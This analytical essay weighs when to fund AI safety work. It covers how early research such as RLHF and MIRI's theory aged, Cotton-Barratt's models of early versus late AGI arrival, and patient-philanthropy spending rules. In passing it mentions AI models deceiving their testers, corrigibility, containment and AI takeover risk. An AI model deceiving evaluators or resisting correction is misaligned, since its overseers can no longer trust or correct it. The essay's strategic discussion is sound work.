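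There is a better case for the value of the concepts. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that the original mathematical programme was a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The same employee said a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Employees have reasons to judge their organisation's past kindly, but the claim about concepts has independent support. The 2018 plan for extending preference learning cites several MIRI papers among the work it builds on. *Interactive Alignment* (2026), which is about populations of AI agents, still cites MIRI's 2015 work on corrigibility, the problem of making an AI accept correction from its operators.

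Critics in the same comments argued that Yudkowsky had expected AGI to come from hand-written symbolic programs and had never explained the change to deep learning. The employee replied that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about architecture, and that his wrong guesses about it didn't affect the main argument. The 2014 agenda partly supports the employee's reply, since it discusses systems that learn their goals from training data. It warns that a system trained on examples of happy humans might learn to value human-shaped things that imitate happiness. This reasonably describes a problem researchers now study in neural networks, though the agenda had no method for solving it.

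MIRI also employed people who went on to lead safety research elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger were on its staff in 2020. Shlegeris later ran Redwood Research, which helped to develop AI control, and Hubinger later led alignment research at Anthropic. MIRI also helped to set up a shared office for Redwood and other organisations. Shlegeris and Hubinger might have had similar careers without MIRI, but these are roughly the benefits that Ord expected from early research.

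### Looking inside networks

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, depends much more on how the network is built. Before 2020, Olah and other researchers mostly studied networks that classify images. They could find out what a neuron responded to by starting with an image of random noise and adjusting its pixels until the neuron was strongly active. The result might be a picture full of dog snouts or wheels.

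This doesn't work nearly as well for language models, because there is no gradual path from one word to another. Researchers had to develop other tools, such as methods that break a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. But they kept the ambition and some of the concepts, including the idea of tracing circuits of connected neurons. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives the subject its own category, so companies thought it worth continuing. As evidence about nearsightedness, this research falls between the preference method, which developers could apply to a new architecture with modest changes, and MIRI's theory, which they have hardly applied at all.

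### How fast safety research ages

Learning from human preferences lasted because it depends on a model's behaviour, which makes it easier to carry across architectures than findings about a model's internals. Practicality alone doesn't explain which lines of research lasted best, since image interpretability was at least as practical as using preferences to teach simulated robots to do backflips. Favouring methods that depend on behaviour is one possible guide for a funder who has to support early technical work, but it is based on very few cases, and a test that looks only at behaviour could miss a model that is deceiving its testers.

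*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) measured the average age of the works that researchers cited between 2013 and 2022. The average age fell by 43 percent in AI subjects, or about 6 percent a year, and by 4 percent over the whole period in other parts of computer science. The fall in AI looks like fast depreciation, and many people who work in the field would recognise it.

But the average age of citations can fall even if old papers stay just as useful. Suppose researchers cite all existing papers equally. If the number of papers published each year has always grown by 10 percent, the average cited paper will be about ten years old. If it has always grown by 20 percent, the average will be about five years. AI publishing grew very fast over this period, so an unknown part of the 43 percent change in citation age comes from the growth in publishing. The figure also doesn't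 directly measure what share of old knowledge still works.

Citations can also overstate how much early work is still used. *Quantifying the Online Long-Term Interest in Research* (2022) describes a study of old papers in which 40 percent of the citations were made for historical reasons and 60 percent because the work was still relevant to research. The mention of corrigibility in *Interactive Alignment* comes in a short survey of earlier work, so it shows little more than that the concept is still familiar. The 2022 paper also reports that some software engineering topics have a cited half-life of nearly fifteen years, meaning that half of a year's citations go to work at least that old. If safety knowledge became obsolete at 3 percent a year, as one published spending model assumes, half of it would still be useful after about twenty-three years. The record doesn't rule out that rate for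 concepts, but it seems optimistic for techniques.

Famous cases such as RLHF make early research look better than it was, because few people remember the projects that led nowhere. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications in the field and found a large increase in research since 2015, with most of the technical issues still open. A fair test would take all the projects from one year, say 2016, and track what became of each. If ten projects of equal cost had produced one lasting method and nine failures, the average project would have kept a tenth of its value, which is Ord's figure. One conspicuous success is therefore compatible with his guess, but also with much higher or lower figures.

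A further problem is that Ord was comparing early research with the same research done later, and nobody observed a field in which people saved their effort until 2020 and then started on language models. *Diary of a Doomer* recalls that practical safety research surged that year, as large language models made the problems obvious and the solutions commercially valuable. Newcomers with much better models might have invented the preference method within a few months, or they might have wasted two years because nobody had written down the problems or trained their teachers.

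### When safety work speeds up AI

The preference method lasted partly because it made AI more useful, and some people think that usefulness made the method harmful. In a 2021 discussion, *What is an example of recent, tangible progress in AI safety research?*, one contributor praised an experiment in which human feedback made a text-summarising model both safer and better. Safety researchers usually worry about an alignment tax, the performance that developers give up to make a system safe. Here the tax was negative, so developers had strong reason to adopt the method and sell more AI as a result.

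*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research among the mistakes the community seems likely to repeat. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected more specifically that the success of ChatGPT, which the commenter mostly credited to RLHF, had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that RLHF itself had a modest effect. He gave more weight to OpenAI's decision to put a conversational assistant in front of the public, which had no idea how good language models already were. He thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

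Christiano's wild guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. He and a commenter who disagreed with him differ on how much to blame one method for a commercial boom, and neither has a good way to measure it.

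Christiano also thought that somebody else would have developed RLHF sooner or later, and that the team behind ChatGPT would have found it or something equally good. This is a decent defence against the charge that the early researchers sped up AI, but it also reduces their credit for making AI safer. If others were about to invent the method anyway, the early work contributed little to either the boom or safety.

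Because of this danger, MIRI kept most of its later research private by default. That limits the harm, but it also means that other researchers can't build on the work and that it can do little to set the course of research outside the organisation.

The harm from bringing AGI forward also depends on which days of safety work we lose. Christiano argued that making the public wake up to AI a week sooner did little harm, because people did so little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018. This is right if safety work grows in response to AI progress, because the busy final years before AGI then still happen in full, only sooner, and the lost week comes from the earlier period, when few people were working on safety. But if safety work grows with the passage of time, because students need a fixed number of years to train and institutions take time to build, an earlier AGI removes a week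 at the end, when far more people would have been working on the problem.

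## Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model: preparing for early or late arrival

If AGI arrives early, people will have done less safety work by then than if it arrives late. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt used this to argue for doing more direct work soon than Ord's advice implied. Only people alive now can prepare for an early arrival, so their work would be a much larger share of the total if AGI came early. Because extra work has diminishing returns, each unit of their work should also achieve more than it would if AGI came late.

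Cotton-Barratt compared a case where people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within twenty years, before about 2035, with one where this happens in the following fifty years. He left out later dates because work done in 2015 would probably matter less for them. The 2035 cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but he thought the best strategies might diverge around then. Early arrival calls for direct research, perhaps with narrow assumptions about what AGI will look like, so that researchers at least solve the problem for some kinds of system. Late arrival leaves time for recruitment and training. He suggested separate efforts for the two cases because a single strategy might not handle both well.

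A reader of his announcement, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what research to prepare for early arrival would involve. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the most plausible designs for AGI, finding ways to contain an AI, and collecting good data on human values in case AI could learn them easily. He said these might all turn out to be useless. His list was a pretty good guess at what safety researchers would be doing ten years later, especially the part about data, since developers now train models on large numbers of human judgments.

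### Problems of unknown difficulty

The value of an extra year of research depends on how hard it is to make AGI safe, which nobody knows. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, from a research group to which Cotton-Barratt belonged, derives an answer from the ignorance itself. Suppose a problem takes some fixed amount of work to solve, and any smaller amount achieves nothing. We don't know the amount even to the nearest factor of ten, so we treat every factor of ten within some plausible range as equally likely. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of having solved the problem after z units of work is

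ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

For example, suppose making AGI safe will take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. That range covers four factors of ten, so going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 also adds 25 points but takes a thousand times as much work.

The value of one more unit of work is the slope of this curve, 1/(z ln(y/x)), which is inversely proportional to the total, z. In the example, an extra researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem in time if the total is 1,000, and a tenth of that if the total is 10,000. The total includes all work done by the time AGI arrives, even work not yet done, because the extra year matters only if it makes the difference between solving the problem in time and failing.

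The marginal value of work doesn't depend much on the exact distribution we assume for a problem's difficulty. The Global Priorities Project also tried a distribution with a long tail of extremely high difficulties and again found a value proportional to 1/z. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt turned from single problems to whole research fields. But logarithmic returns are still an assumption, which fails if success requires a minimum amount of work. Suppose the minimum is 5,000 researcher-years, and people will have done only 1,000 by the time an early AGI arrives. An extra researcher-year of preparation for early arrival is then worthless, however few people are working on it. The assumption would also fail if the work involved many steps that had to be done one after another.

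### If work today doesn't attract more work

Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work other people do later. The value of an extra unit is then the probability of the case it prepares for, multiplied by the relevance of present work to that case, and divided by the total work the case will receive. Writing S for soon and L for later, the ratio of the two values is

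v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the probability of the case and r is the total work before AGI arrives. The relevance, n, measures nearsightedness by comparing a unit of work done now with one done when AGI is almost here. The formula should also include the width of the difficulty range, but Cotton-Barratt dropped it because it makes little difference. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the ratio changes by a factor of two.

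This is a stock model, in which research from any year counts towards the total when AGI arrives. In the model, n acts as depreciation by discounting work that is likely to stop being useful.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute where he worked, for estimates. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that late arrival would receive ten times as much work in total. By these estimates, an extra unit of work for early arrival was worth about three times as much as one for late arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though late arrival was four or five times as likely.

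The factor of 3.3 applies only to the next unit of work. The advantage of working on early arrival shrinks as more people move to it, and disappears once early arrival has a third as much total work as late arrival, up from a tenth. The model therefore supports correcting the shortage of work on early arrival, but gives no reason to abandon work on late arrival.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the result also depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. If the value of an extra unit fell with the square root of the total, the factor of ten would become about 3.2 and the ratio would be 1.04, making the two cases almost equal.

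The amount of later work is uncertain, and Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the formula should therefore use the average of 1/r, which gives extra weight to futures in which few people work on safety. Suppose people will have done 1,000 units of work if AI arrives early, and either 1,000 or 19,000, with equal probability, if it arrives late. The late average is 10,000, ten times the early total, but averaging 1/r gives a factor of only 1.9, because half the time the late total is no larger than the early one. Using 1.9 instead of 10 lowers the ratio from 3.3 to about 0.6. A funder who thinks the field might stagnate should therefore give much less weight to the argument for preparing for early arrival.

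### If work attracts more work

The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work brings in more work in proportion. If someone increases all the work ever done on a problem by 1 percent today, the total will still be 1 percent higher when AGI arrives. Under logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase is worth the same whatever the total is, so the arrival date drops out. What matters is how large a percentage one unit adds now, and this depends only on past work, h:

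v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

The median estimate was that late arrival had already received three times as much work as early arrival. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for late arrival was worth about half as much again. (Relevance doesn't appear in this formula, presumably because past and present work are about equally nearsighted, so it cancels.)

Some made-up totals that match the medians show why the answer flips. Suppose people have done 10 units of work for early arrival and 30 for late arrival, and these will grow to 100 and 1,000 by the time each is needed. If work attracts no further work, one extra unit adds 1 percent to the early total and 0.1 percent to the late total, a tenfold advantage for early arrival. If work grows in proportion, the extra early unit becomes 10 units and adds 10 percent, while the extra late unit becomes 33 and adds 3.3 percent, so the advantage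 is only threefold. To make up for the lower probability of early arrival, the other factors have to multiply to more than about 4.5. The tenfold advantage times 1.5 is 15, which is enough, but the threefold advantage times 1.5 is only about 4.5, which isn't.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. He also said the growth model probably overstated the value of preparing for late arrival, because it assumes that the work grows exponentially until AGI arrives. If the field reaches a plateau first, as Ord expected movements to do, much of the benefit of an early unit of work will have disappeared by then.

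Starting from 3.3, a unit of work for late arrival has to bring in about 2.3 further units to match a unit of early work that brings in none, or fewer if the later work is better aimed. Good recruitment could easily achieve this, since Ord thought an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred later ones, but it would be hard to achieve with an ordinary research paper. Cotton-Barratt concluded that work for late arrival should be chosen largely for its ability to attract attention and more work.

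### Twenty-three guesses

The numbers behind both models are personal estimates. Eight researchers estimated the ratio of probabilities after discussing it, so their answers weren't independent. The other three ratios had five estimates each, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
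| Total work, later to soon | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work, later to soon | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| **Direct-value model** | | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| **Growth model** | | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

In the direct-value model, combining the lowest estimates makes work for late arrival about eight times as valuable as work for early arrival, while combining the highest makes work for early arrival 153 times as valuable as work for late arrival. No one person necessarily held either combination of views. If we keep the median probability ratio and try all twenty-five pairings of the relevance and total-work estimates, nineteen favour early arrival. In the growth model, with the same probability ratio, three of the five estimates of past work favour late arrival. The direction of each result is therefore a bit more robust than the extremes suggest, but it still depends on the opinions of a few colleagues.

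Multiplying medians also ignores correlations between the answers. For example, someone who expects AGI soon may also expect a rush of safety funding, which would raise the total work done if AGI arrives early. The planned Global Priorities Project follow-up to estimate nearsightedness would have accounted for these correlations by combining all the inputs into one joint probability distribution. Cotton-Barratt also reported that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion.

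Cotton-Barratt concluded that preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival were of broadly similar value, meaning that neither was several orders of magnitude better. An unusually good opportunity in one would therefore often beat a typical opportunity in the other. His models also gave weak support for doing more to prepare for early arrival.

As a check, Cotton-Barratt asked how people would err without a model. They might prepare too much for early arrival because they like problems that are close and concrete, or too little because they hate looking silly. If early arrival has a 1 percent chance, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99 percent chance of seeming to have wasted them. He thought the fear of embarrassment was the stronger influence and kept people away from work on early arrival. He also saw a danger that a large, confident effort could discredit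 the whole subject if AGI didn't arrive when expected.

### The same sum with newer forecasts

The year 2035 is now less than a decade away, and the probabilities have changed. For example, if we move the cut-off to 2039 and use the fairly slow forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert's answers imply roughly a 20 percent chance of early arrival and a 60 percent chance of late arrival, a ratio of 0.33. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-value model gives 5 and the growth model gives 1.

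Forecasts of earlier arrival make a much bigger difference. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster gave an 80 percent chance by January 2035 of AI that can replace a company's human programmers, if progress is as fast as technically feasible. AGI is a higher bar, so suppose it has a 70 percent chance of arriving before 2035 and a 20 percent chance in the fifty years after. The ratio of probabilities is then 3.5, the direct-value model gives about 53, and even the growth model gives 10.5.

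These calculations update one input and leave the others at their 2015 values, when almost nobody was preparing for either early or late arrival. Much of today's safety research is about large language models, so early arrival may have received more work than late arrival. If it has received three times as much, the growth model gives 0.11 on the slow forecast and about 1.2 on the fast one. Someone who accepts the slow forecast and is good at building organisations would then have a strong reason to prepare for late arrival. The cut-off between early and late should probably move too. Cotton-Barratt put it where the best strategies diverge, which may now be around 2030 for someone deciding whether to train students or run experiments.

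### Whether effort does more if AGI comes soon

Forethought separates the probability of an arrival date from leverage, its term for how much a given effort achieves if AI research becomes fully automated by that date. Leverage is everything in Cotton-Barratt's formula except p. Forethought compares the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It thinks the common argument that leverage is highest for the earliest dates leaves out a lot, though it agrees that those dates are the most neglected and that they carry a greater risk of AI takeover, which leaves more risk to remove.

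With more time, people can build up money, researchers and knowledge, and learn which problems matter. They may also get more from their money. If AI capabilities increase more slowly, as Forethought expects if AI arrives later, there could be a long period in which funders can use AI systems that do research about as well as people and are still under control. Once one such system can do a job, a funder can pay for as many copies as the budget allows, without having to recruit anyone or accept lower quality. But governments and other donors will have had longer to notice the problem, so the remaining funding opportunities may be worse.

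Forethought also adds a term for the value of the future if people prevent a takeover. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model has no such term and treats averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever it happens. But preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a handful of people seize control of the world instead. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the note, each estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in power, and avoiding serious failures in how society reflects and makes bargains. Multiplying the four gave Taylor 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. (Her listed probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14.) MacAskill's figures were far lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but also highest for 2035.

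Forethought's main worry for 2027 is that very sudden progress would make it easier for a small group to take power. Its main worry for 2045 is that China has a better chance of leading, because it thinks extreme concentration of power is more likely there. On Forethought's figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29 to 54 percent more in 2035 than in 2027. If we treat those years as stand-ins for early and late arrival and divide the 3.3 by 1.29 and 1.54, it falls to between 2.1 and 2.6. This is a substantial correction, but the result still favors preparing for early arrival. The correction is also uncertain, since Forethought says that the same exercise on a different day could easily have ranked 2027 highest.

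The larger disagreement with the 2015 result is about growth, and Forethought's answer depends on whether someone is contributing work or money. It advises aiming direct work at earlier arrival dates than money, which is roughly what the two models imply if we apply each to the resource it describes best. The direct-value model roughly fits an experienced researcher's next year of work, since nobody can save it for later. The growth model is a better fit for a donation that can be invested or used to build an organisation.

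Forethought sorts other kinds of work in the same way. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if AI research is automated by 2027. Outreach to school and university students is worth much more if that happens in 2035 or 2045, and so is support for junior politicians, who need time to reach more powerful offices. Building up AI safety research in China also takes time, and China is more likely to be decisive if automation comes later. Work to improve the future once people have avoided a takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI, has the most leverage if automation is ten or more years away, mainly because humanity is then more likely to survive the transition.

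Ord now accepts part of the argument for preparing for early arrival. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he agrees that this work is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But he thinks some people in AI safety have become overconfident about early dates. He still defends slow projects, and suspects that people avoid them because they would feel like fools if AGI made several years of their work obsolete. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt had worried that fear of looking foolish would put people off preparing for early arrival, so this fear seems able to discourage either kind of work, depending on what other people expect.

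Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or in more than ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case there is no time to build anything, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's idea of separate efforts, but research can serve both early and late scenarios better than an evacuation plan can. Forethought notes that direct work aimed at early arrival also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. A programme for school students, by contrast, will do almost nothing to help if AGI arrives in 2027.

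Both of Cotton-Barratt's models treat the two cases as independent, so they leave out any value that carries over from one to the other. Suppose that a unit of work for early arrival also does half as much good in the late case as a unit aimed at that case, and that work for late arrival does nothing in the early case. The direct-value ratio, which already favoured early arrival, rises from 3.3 to 3.8. The growth ratio rises from 0.66 to 1.16, so it now favours early arrival too. On the 2015 medians, the growth ratio favours early arrival once about a third of the value carries over. The preference-learning research of 2017 would probably have met that threshold, but MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent would not have.

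## Patient philanthropy: investing now to give later

The economist Philip Trammell has made the strongest general case for investing money now and giving it away later. His argument applies to patient philanthropists, donors who care about later beneficiaries nearly as much as present ones. Most people are less patient, and Trammell argues that their impatience makes waiting profitable for anyone who doesn't share it.

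The interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) explains the idea. Suppose an investment turns a dollar into $1.06 in a year, while the cost of making somebody better off by a fixed amount rises by 4 percent, because people get richer and each extra dollar means less to them. If people cared equally about their welfare in both years, they would save more until the two rates were equal. The rates stay apart because people would rather have the benefit now. A donor who doesn't mind when the benefit comes can do about 2 percent more good by waiting a year, and nearly seven times as much good by waiting a century.

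Trammell uses land as an example. A hundred-year lease on a plot costs about 90 percent as much as buying it outright, so someone who buys the plot and sells the lease gets all use of the land after the first hundred years for about a tenth of the purchase price.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objected that if $10 billion invested at 7 percent becomes $8.68 trillion in a century, a donor could give poor people the $10 billion now and let them invest it. If they spend it on food and medicine instead, they presumably have good reasons. Trammell replied that a donor should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than those people would like. He added that his argument doesn't require waiting a hundred years, and that giving now could well be better than waiting that long.

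This defence is reasonable for cash transfers but applies poorly to AI risk. The gap between 6 and 4 percent exists because the same people set both the return on investments and the value of an extra dollar of consumption. Nothing similar ties investment returns to the cost of preventing a catastrophe. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which leans towards waiting, acknowledges there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

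### When other donors spend first

Trammell's formal model applies more widely because it covers how donors respond to one another. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models several donors who fund the same cause but discount the future at different rates. Each has a fixed budget and chooses only when to spend it. In the simplest settings, the patient donors spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

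Suppose two donors fund work over two periods. The impatient donor has $60 million, the patient donor has $40 million, and the money earns no interest. Returns are logarithmic in each period's total spending. The patient donor values both periods equally and would like $50 million spent in each. The impatient donor cares half as much about the second period as the first, and would prefer to spend about $67 million in the first and $33 million in the second.

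If the patient donor splits its $40 million evenly between the two periods, the impatient donor can hold back about $13 million and get exactly the division it wants. If the patient donor saves everything, the impatient donor spends its whole $60 million at once, and the second period gets $40 million instead of $33 million. Neither donor can then get closer to its preferred division by moving money, because the impatient donor has no savings to spend earlier and the patient donor has no early spending to postpone.

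The result is still closer to what the impatient donor wanted, and Trammell finds that impatient donors generally have a first-mover advantage. He also finds that patience matters most for small donors. As a patient donor's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero, the payoff from following its own schedule, relative to following a less patient one, typically grows without limit. A patient donor with 1 percent of a field's money should therefore be especially reluctant to spend on the same schedule as everyone else.

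All this assumes that other donors spend early, but in AI safety they may spend late. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, expected Anthropic's employees to become large donors to causes he supports, and decided that he should probably give more before they did. He regretted not giving more to the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, began supporting it. He acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that its employees might have to wait a long time to sell shares, or that they might prefer other causes. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, so AI safety could have far more money in a few years. If so, Trammell's reasoning implies that a patient donor should give before the others do.

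### How much to spend each year

Few donors want to save everything, so they need a rate. The standard rule comes from a model of saving that Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, gives a version for philanthropy and credits its formulation to Trammell. It assumes that one donor funds the whole cause, or that all the donors coordinate, which removes the strategic problem. The donor should then spend this share of the fund each year:

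r − (r − δ)/η.

Here r is the return on investments after inflation, and δ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future spending loses value. The curvature, η, measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish within a year. Doubling the year's spending halves the value of the next dollar if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

If r = 5 percent and δ = 1 percent, a dollar saved for a year grows by 5 percent and loses 1 percent of its value to the discount, so waiting gains about 4 percent. The donor should keep moving money into next year until an extra dollar spent then is worth 4 percent less than one spent this year, which cancels the gain. If η = 2, this happens when next year's spending is 2 percent higher than this year's. The best plan therefore raises spending by (r − δ)/η, or 2 percent, every year.

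For spending to rise by 2 percent a year indefinitely, the fund has to grow by 2 percent a year too. If it grows more slowly, it runs out, and if it grows faster, it accumulates money that nobody spends. The fund earns 5 percent a year, so the donor can spend 3 percent of it each year. A foundation with $100 million would spend $3 million in the first year. After twenty-five years, it would have about $164 million and be spending $4.9 million a year.

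If η is 1, meaning that returns to spending are logarithmic, the donor spends a share δ of the fund each year, whatever the investment return r. The table gives the share to spend when r is 5 percent.

| Discount rate (δ) | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 12.5% |

The rule can break down when returns diminish slowly. If η is 0.5 and δ is 1 percent, it gives minus 3 percent, because there is no best plan. However long the donor waits, waiting a little longer would be better.

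The formula also treats each year separately, so the value of this year's spending doesn't depend on how much anybody spent before. This suits recurring expenses, such as a guard's wages, better than spending that builds on earlier work, such as adding bricks to a wall. A commenter on *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, a discussion of Trammell's interview, argued to him that a lasting reduction in existential risk can compete with investment returns in a way that a temporary one can't, because it lowers the risk in every later year and so has something like a compounding effect.

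### What belongs in the discount rate

In Ramsey's rule, a patient philanthropist's δ covers the chances that the money will do less good later, or none, rather than a view that later people matter less. Dickens divides these chances into several kinds and offers yearly rates that he calls extremely preliminary guesses.

| Reason the money may do no good later | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.0013% to 0.26% |
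| AI causes extinction or makes money useless | 0.1% to 2.97% |
| Governments seize assets across a whole country | about 0.05% |
| A long-lived institution drifts from its values or loses its assets | about 0.5% |
| An individual donor's values drift | about 10% |

The rates overlap, so a donor shouldn't simply add them. The figure for seizure comes from twenty-three major countries between 1900 and 2018, of which only Russia and China had nationwide expropriations. The figure for institutions comes from what Trammell described as a cursory look at foundations of the past thousand years. Partial losses, such as a bad decade for shares, are counted in r instead.

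The rate for individuals is by far the highest. Someone with a 10 percent chance each year of losing interest has only about a 35 percent chance of still wanting to give after ten years. Putting the money into a fund that can pay only charities removes much of this risk, though the trustees' priorities may differ from the donor's.

Changes in giving opportunities can raise or lower δ. It falls if donors learn to find better projects, because money then gains value with time, and it rises if other donors fund the best projects first.

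For AI, the 2020 figures are out of date. The highest came from Metaculus, whose median date for AGI has since moved from 2043 to 2030. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within four years, the constant yearly hazard is about 17 percent. If AGI always makes money useless and everything else adds 1 percent, δ is 18 percent, and the foundation should spend 11.5 percent a year if η is 2, or 18 percent if η is 1. On the slower forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, the hazard from AGI is about 3 percent, and the spending rates fall to 4.5 and 4 percent respectively. The AGI forecast affects the spending rate far more than the risk of expropriation does.

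These figures are upper bounds in one respect, because money might still be useful after AGI. Dickens thinks AI could well use a donor's accumulated resources to go on doing good. But if a fund exists to prevent an AI catastrophe, money left over when AGI arrives is too late, because either the danger has passed or the catastrophe has happened. The money could still serve its purpose only if the transition were drawn out, with dangerous systems arriving over many years.

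A further problem with treating AGI as just another hazard to the fund is that Ramsey's rule takes δ as given, while safety spending aims to reduce one part of it. Dickens notes this and suggests that lowering the discount rate, mainly by reducing existential risk, could itself be valuable philanthropy. A constant δ also can't represent a hazard that rises as AGI gets closer, which is why Dickens, and later Cook and Corlouer, built models with a probability distribution over AGI dates.

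### Is this the most influential time?

Instead of spending at a steady rate, patient donors can wait for a time when money does unusual good. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the present probably isn't the best such time. He reasoned that if humanity has a thousand centuries ahead and we know nothing else about them, the chance that this century matters most is about one in a thousand. He also argued that people keep getting better at knowing how to do good, so later donors should be able to use the same resources more wisely.

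Wiblin and colleagues give the example of a donor two hundred years ago who wanted to fight malaria. Insecticide-treated bed nets didn't exist, nobody knew about germs, and medicine had little science behind it. Saving the money for a later generation would probably have done much more good. Trammell also finds it suspicious that people working on global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk have so often concluded, each for different reasons, that their own cause needs money now.

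The suspicion is fair, but one in a thousand is only a starting point. The first AGI can arrive only once, and the evidence that it may arrive soon is much more specific than a general feeling that one's own time matters. The case for giving now also holds if money does more good now than at any later date the fund can reach, even if this is not the most influential century ever.

At 5 percent a year, money grows to about 2.65 times its original value in twenty years. If the fund is certain to survive, spending now must be at least 2.65 times as effective per dollar as spending then. If there is a 50 percent chance that AGI ends the opportunity to spend the money first, that threshold falls to about 1.3 times. The value of humanity's future barely affects either threshold.

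MacAskill's later work makes explicit when the waiting should end. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) suggests a fund that would pay out when a good opportunity to shape the long-term future arises, and gives the phase before the widespread deployment of advanced AI as an example. Someone who thinks that phase has begun can accept nearly everything MacAskill wrote about waiting and still conclude that it is time to spend.

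Trammell agrees that donors should spend much more at a pivotal moment, though in the 2020 interview he guessed that the world wasn't in an extreme version of one. He didn't think patient donors should make an exception for COVID-19, which began spreading after the recording. Most of its damage would come within a few years, so governments and impatient donors had strong reason to pay for the response. Patient donors should save their money for crises with unusually lasting effects. Few crises, if any, would have more lasting effects than a permanent loss of control over AI.

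The labels "patient" and "urgent" can also mislead. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs giving later* tentatively recommends that both patient and urgent longtermists spend rather than save, though it is slightly more favourable to saving in the urgent case. Someone who expects the decisive years to come in the 2030s can save for a definite date, while someone who looks centuries ahead may do better by building institutions and spreading ideas that grow by themselves.

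### The fund that waits

In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, which the cities were to invest and could spend in full only after two hundred years. By 1990 Boston had $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million. Founders Pledge, an organisation that helps entrepreneurs give money away, opens its *Investing to give report* (2020) with this story and then asks whether a modern donor could do better.

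Its researchers imagined a donor called Mary, who has $1 million and can either give it to the best long-term projects now or invest it for ten years. They multiplied three factors: the growth of her money, the chance that it still goes to good projects, and the cost-effectiveness of the best projects in ten years relative to now. They estimated that investing has a 70 percent chance of doing more good than giving now, and that it would do nine times as much good on average.

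The ninefold average has a wide 90 percent interval, from 0.1 to nearly 40, so Mary could end up with a tenth of the impact of giving now. The researchers expected her money roughly to double in a typical decade, before inflation, which is why investing usually does more good than giving now in their model. The remaining factor of about 4.5 comes mainly from experts who thought donors might learn enough in ten years to find projects more than ten times as cost-effective. The experts disagreed about this, and the researchers acknowledged that more money entering the field could outweigh the learning. For helping people alive today, where donors already know more, the average fell to 2.1 and investing had only a 50 percent chance of doing more good.

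Mary benefits from this learning without funding it, because other people do the research whether she gives or not. That is close to true for one donor with $1 million, but if most AI safety funders waited to learn from one another, much of the learning would never happen. Founders Pledge left out gifts that work like investments, such as recruiting other donors, though it thought these might match or beat the returns on shares. It also warned that its advice becomes less valid above $100 million, because a donor that large changes how much the whole field spends. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, reported in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* that its main backer, Good Ventures, was approaching a level of spending that would use up the money within its founders' lifetimes.

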